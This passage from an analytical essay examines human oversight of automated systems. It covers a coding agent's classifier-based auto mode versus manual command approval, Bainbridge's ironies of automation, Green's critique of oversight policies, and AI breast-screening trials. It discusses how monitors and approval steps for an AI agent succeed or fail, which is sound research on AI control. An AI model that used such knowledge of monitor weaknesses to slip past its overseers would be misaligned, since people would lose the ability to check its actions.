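Under manual approval, people didn't review every command either. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those users had very broad rules of a kind that auto mode ignores. Some of the harm under manual approval may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed, rather than from careless approvals.

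The experiment with 1,053 testers did compare people and the classifier on the same commands, and its result also favors the classifier. Together, the two results make a reasonable case that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but they provide little evidence about careful review. They are also weak evidence for sending exceptions to people, because most of auto mode's blocks go back to the agent and never reach a person.

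### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument against leaving people only the difficult cases. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where automation had turned operators into monitors.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of the hardest ones. People lose skills they no longer practise, so an operator who has to take over in an emergency may be out of practice just when the job needs unusual skill. Operators can't make up for this by watching closely, because even a motivated person struggles to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Companies also install automation because it does the job better than the operator, yet they expect the operator to notice when the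 automation is wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

The Uber operator who looked away from the road fits this account closely. Exception routing avoids part of the problem, because reviewers don't have to watch a long stream of normal cases for rare trouble. In AITIC, radiologists found 20 cancers per 1,000 examinations read under the AI strategy, compared with 6.3 under standard reading. They also had to decide every case they saw, which is more engaging than monitoring.

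Loss of skill is harder to dismiss, and neither trial tested it. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations they would read, so about half their sessions were ordinary reading without AI. AITIC continued standard double reading throughout. The trials therefore cannot show how well radiologists would perform after ten years of reading only what the AI sends them, or how new radiologists would learn what a normal scan looks like. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time.

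Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on practice and simulators. A screening clinic could have its radiologists read a random share of the low-risk scans without AI. That would keep their skills up and also serve as an audit, but it would use some of the time that routing saves.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble telling the two apart. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and by shifting blame for the algorithms' mistakes from the agency and the vendor to the employee who signed off.

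The 1.2-second refusals at Cigna and the MiDAS cases that went to an investigator both support his argument. Both organizations could point to a human step in their process, but that step stopped few of the errors.

One reply is that poor oversight can still be better than none. Michigan's investigators made errors about half as often as the computer, though perhaps partly because they handled different cases. Green could also answer that Michigan might never have been able to run the system without the appearance of human review.

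MASAI is better evidence, because its radiologists did overrule the AI. The software flagged about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the flagged women. In the first 80,000 women, 72% of the flagged women they recalled had cancer, so they were choosing well among the AI's warnings, although some of the women they cleared may have developed cancer later.

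Green left open the possibility that oversight could work, so this doesn't refute him. He proposed that agencies should have to provide evidence that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. MASAI is roughly the kind of evidence he asked for, and few other organisations that cite human oversight have anything comparable. Anthropic's case for auto mode also starts from the observation that people approve requests reflexively, but auto mode replaces most of the approvals with a classifier. By Green's standard, the classifier would need independent evidence too.

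### Conditions for safer routing

The screening trials worked under conditions that other systems often lack. One was good evidence about where the exceptions were. Earlier studies of the same software version, using old scans with known outcomes, had found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers among examinations with a score of 10. Developers of a coding agent have no comparable archive of allowed actions with verified outcomes, and would have to build one through random audits.

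The people who received the exceptions were also good at judging them. Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. In the studies by Xu, Shi and their colleagues, where the reviewers were members of the public, sending questions to people barely helped or made results slightly worse. Whether specialists would do better at judging an AI agent's plans is largely untested.

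Time pressure was low in MASAI because women come to screening by appointment, which makes the workload predictable, and a late reading usually only delays a letter. A taxi fleet in a blackout has neither advantage. MASAI also had a sound fallback, standard double reading, for examinations that Transpara couldn't score, but these were only 0.7% of the total. If Transpara had failed completely for a month, the clinic would have needed about 80% more readings than usual, and the trial didn't test whether a clinic that had cut its staff could cope.

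Errors also came to light without anyone having to complain, because Sweden keeps a cancer registry, whereas an insurer has no similar record of the inflated repair bills it paid by mistake. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women, and they watched for a drop in recalls as an early warning.

Even within breast screening, the results may not carry over everywhere. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who runs a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that MASAI used one AI system, one type of machine and fairly experienced radiologists in a single country (*A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, 2026). But a British trial of another system found that AI could increase detection by 10.4% (Pickover, *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload*, 2026),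 so the benefit of AI support probably isn't unique to Transpara.

Better sorting also has to relieve the step that causes the harm. Reading a chest X-ray a day earlier makes little difference if the patient then waits weeks for the next scan. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which AI set the order for reading chest X-rays requested by UK family doctors and other primary care staff. The AI ordering did not significantly affect the path to a lung cancer diagnosis, and they advise against using AI this way in that setting.
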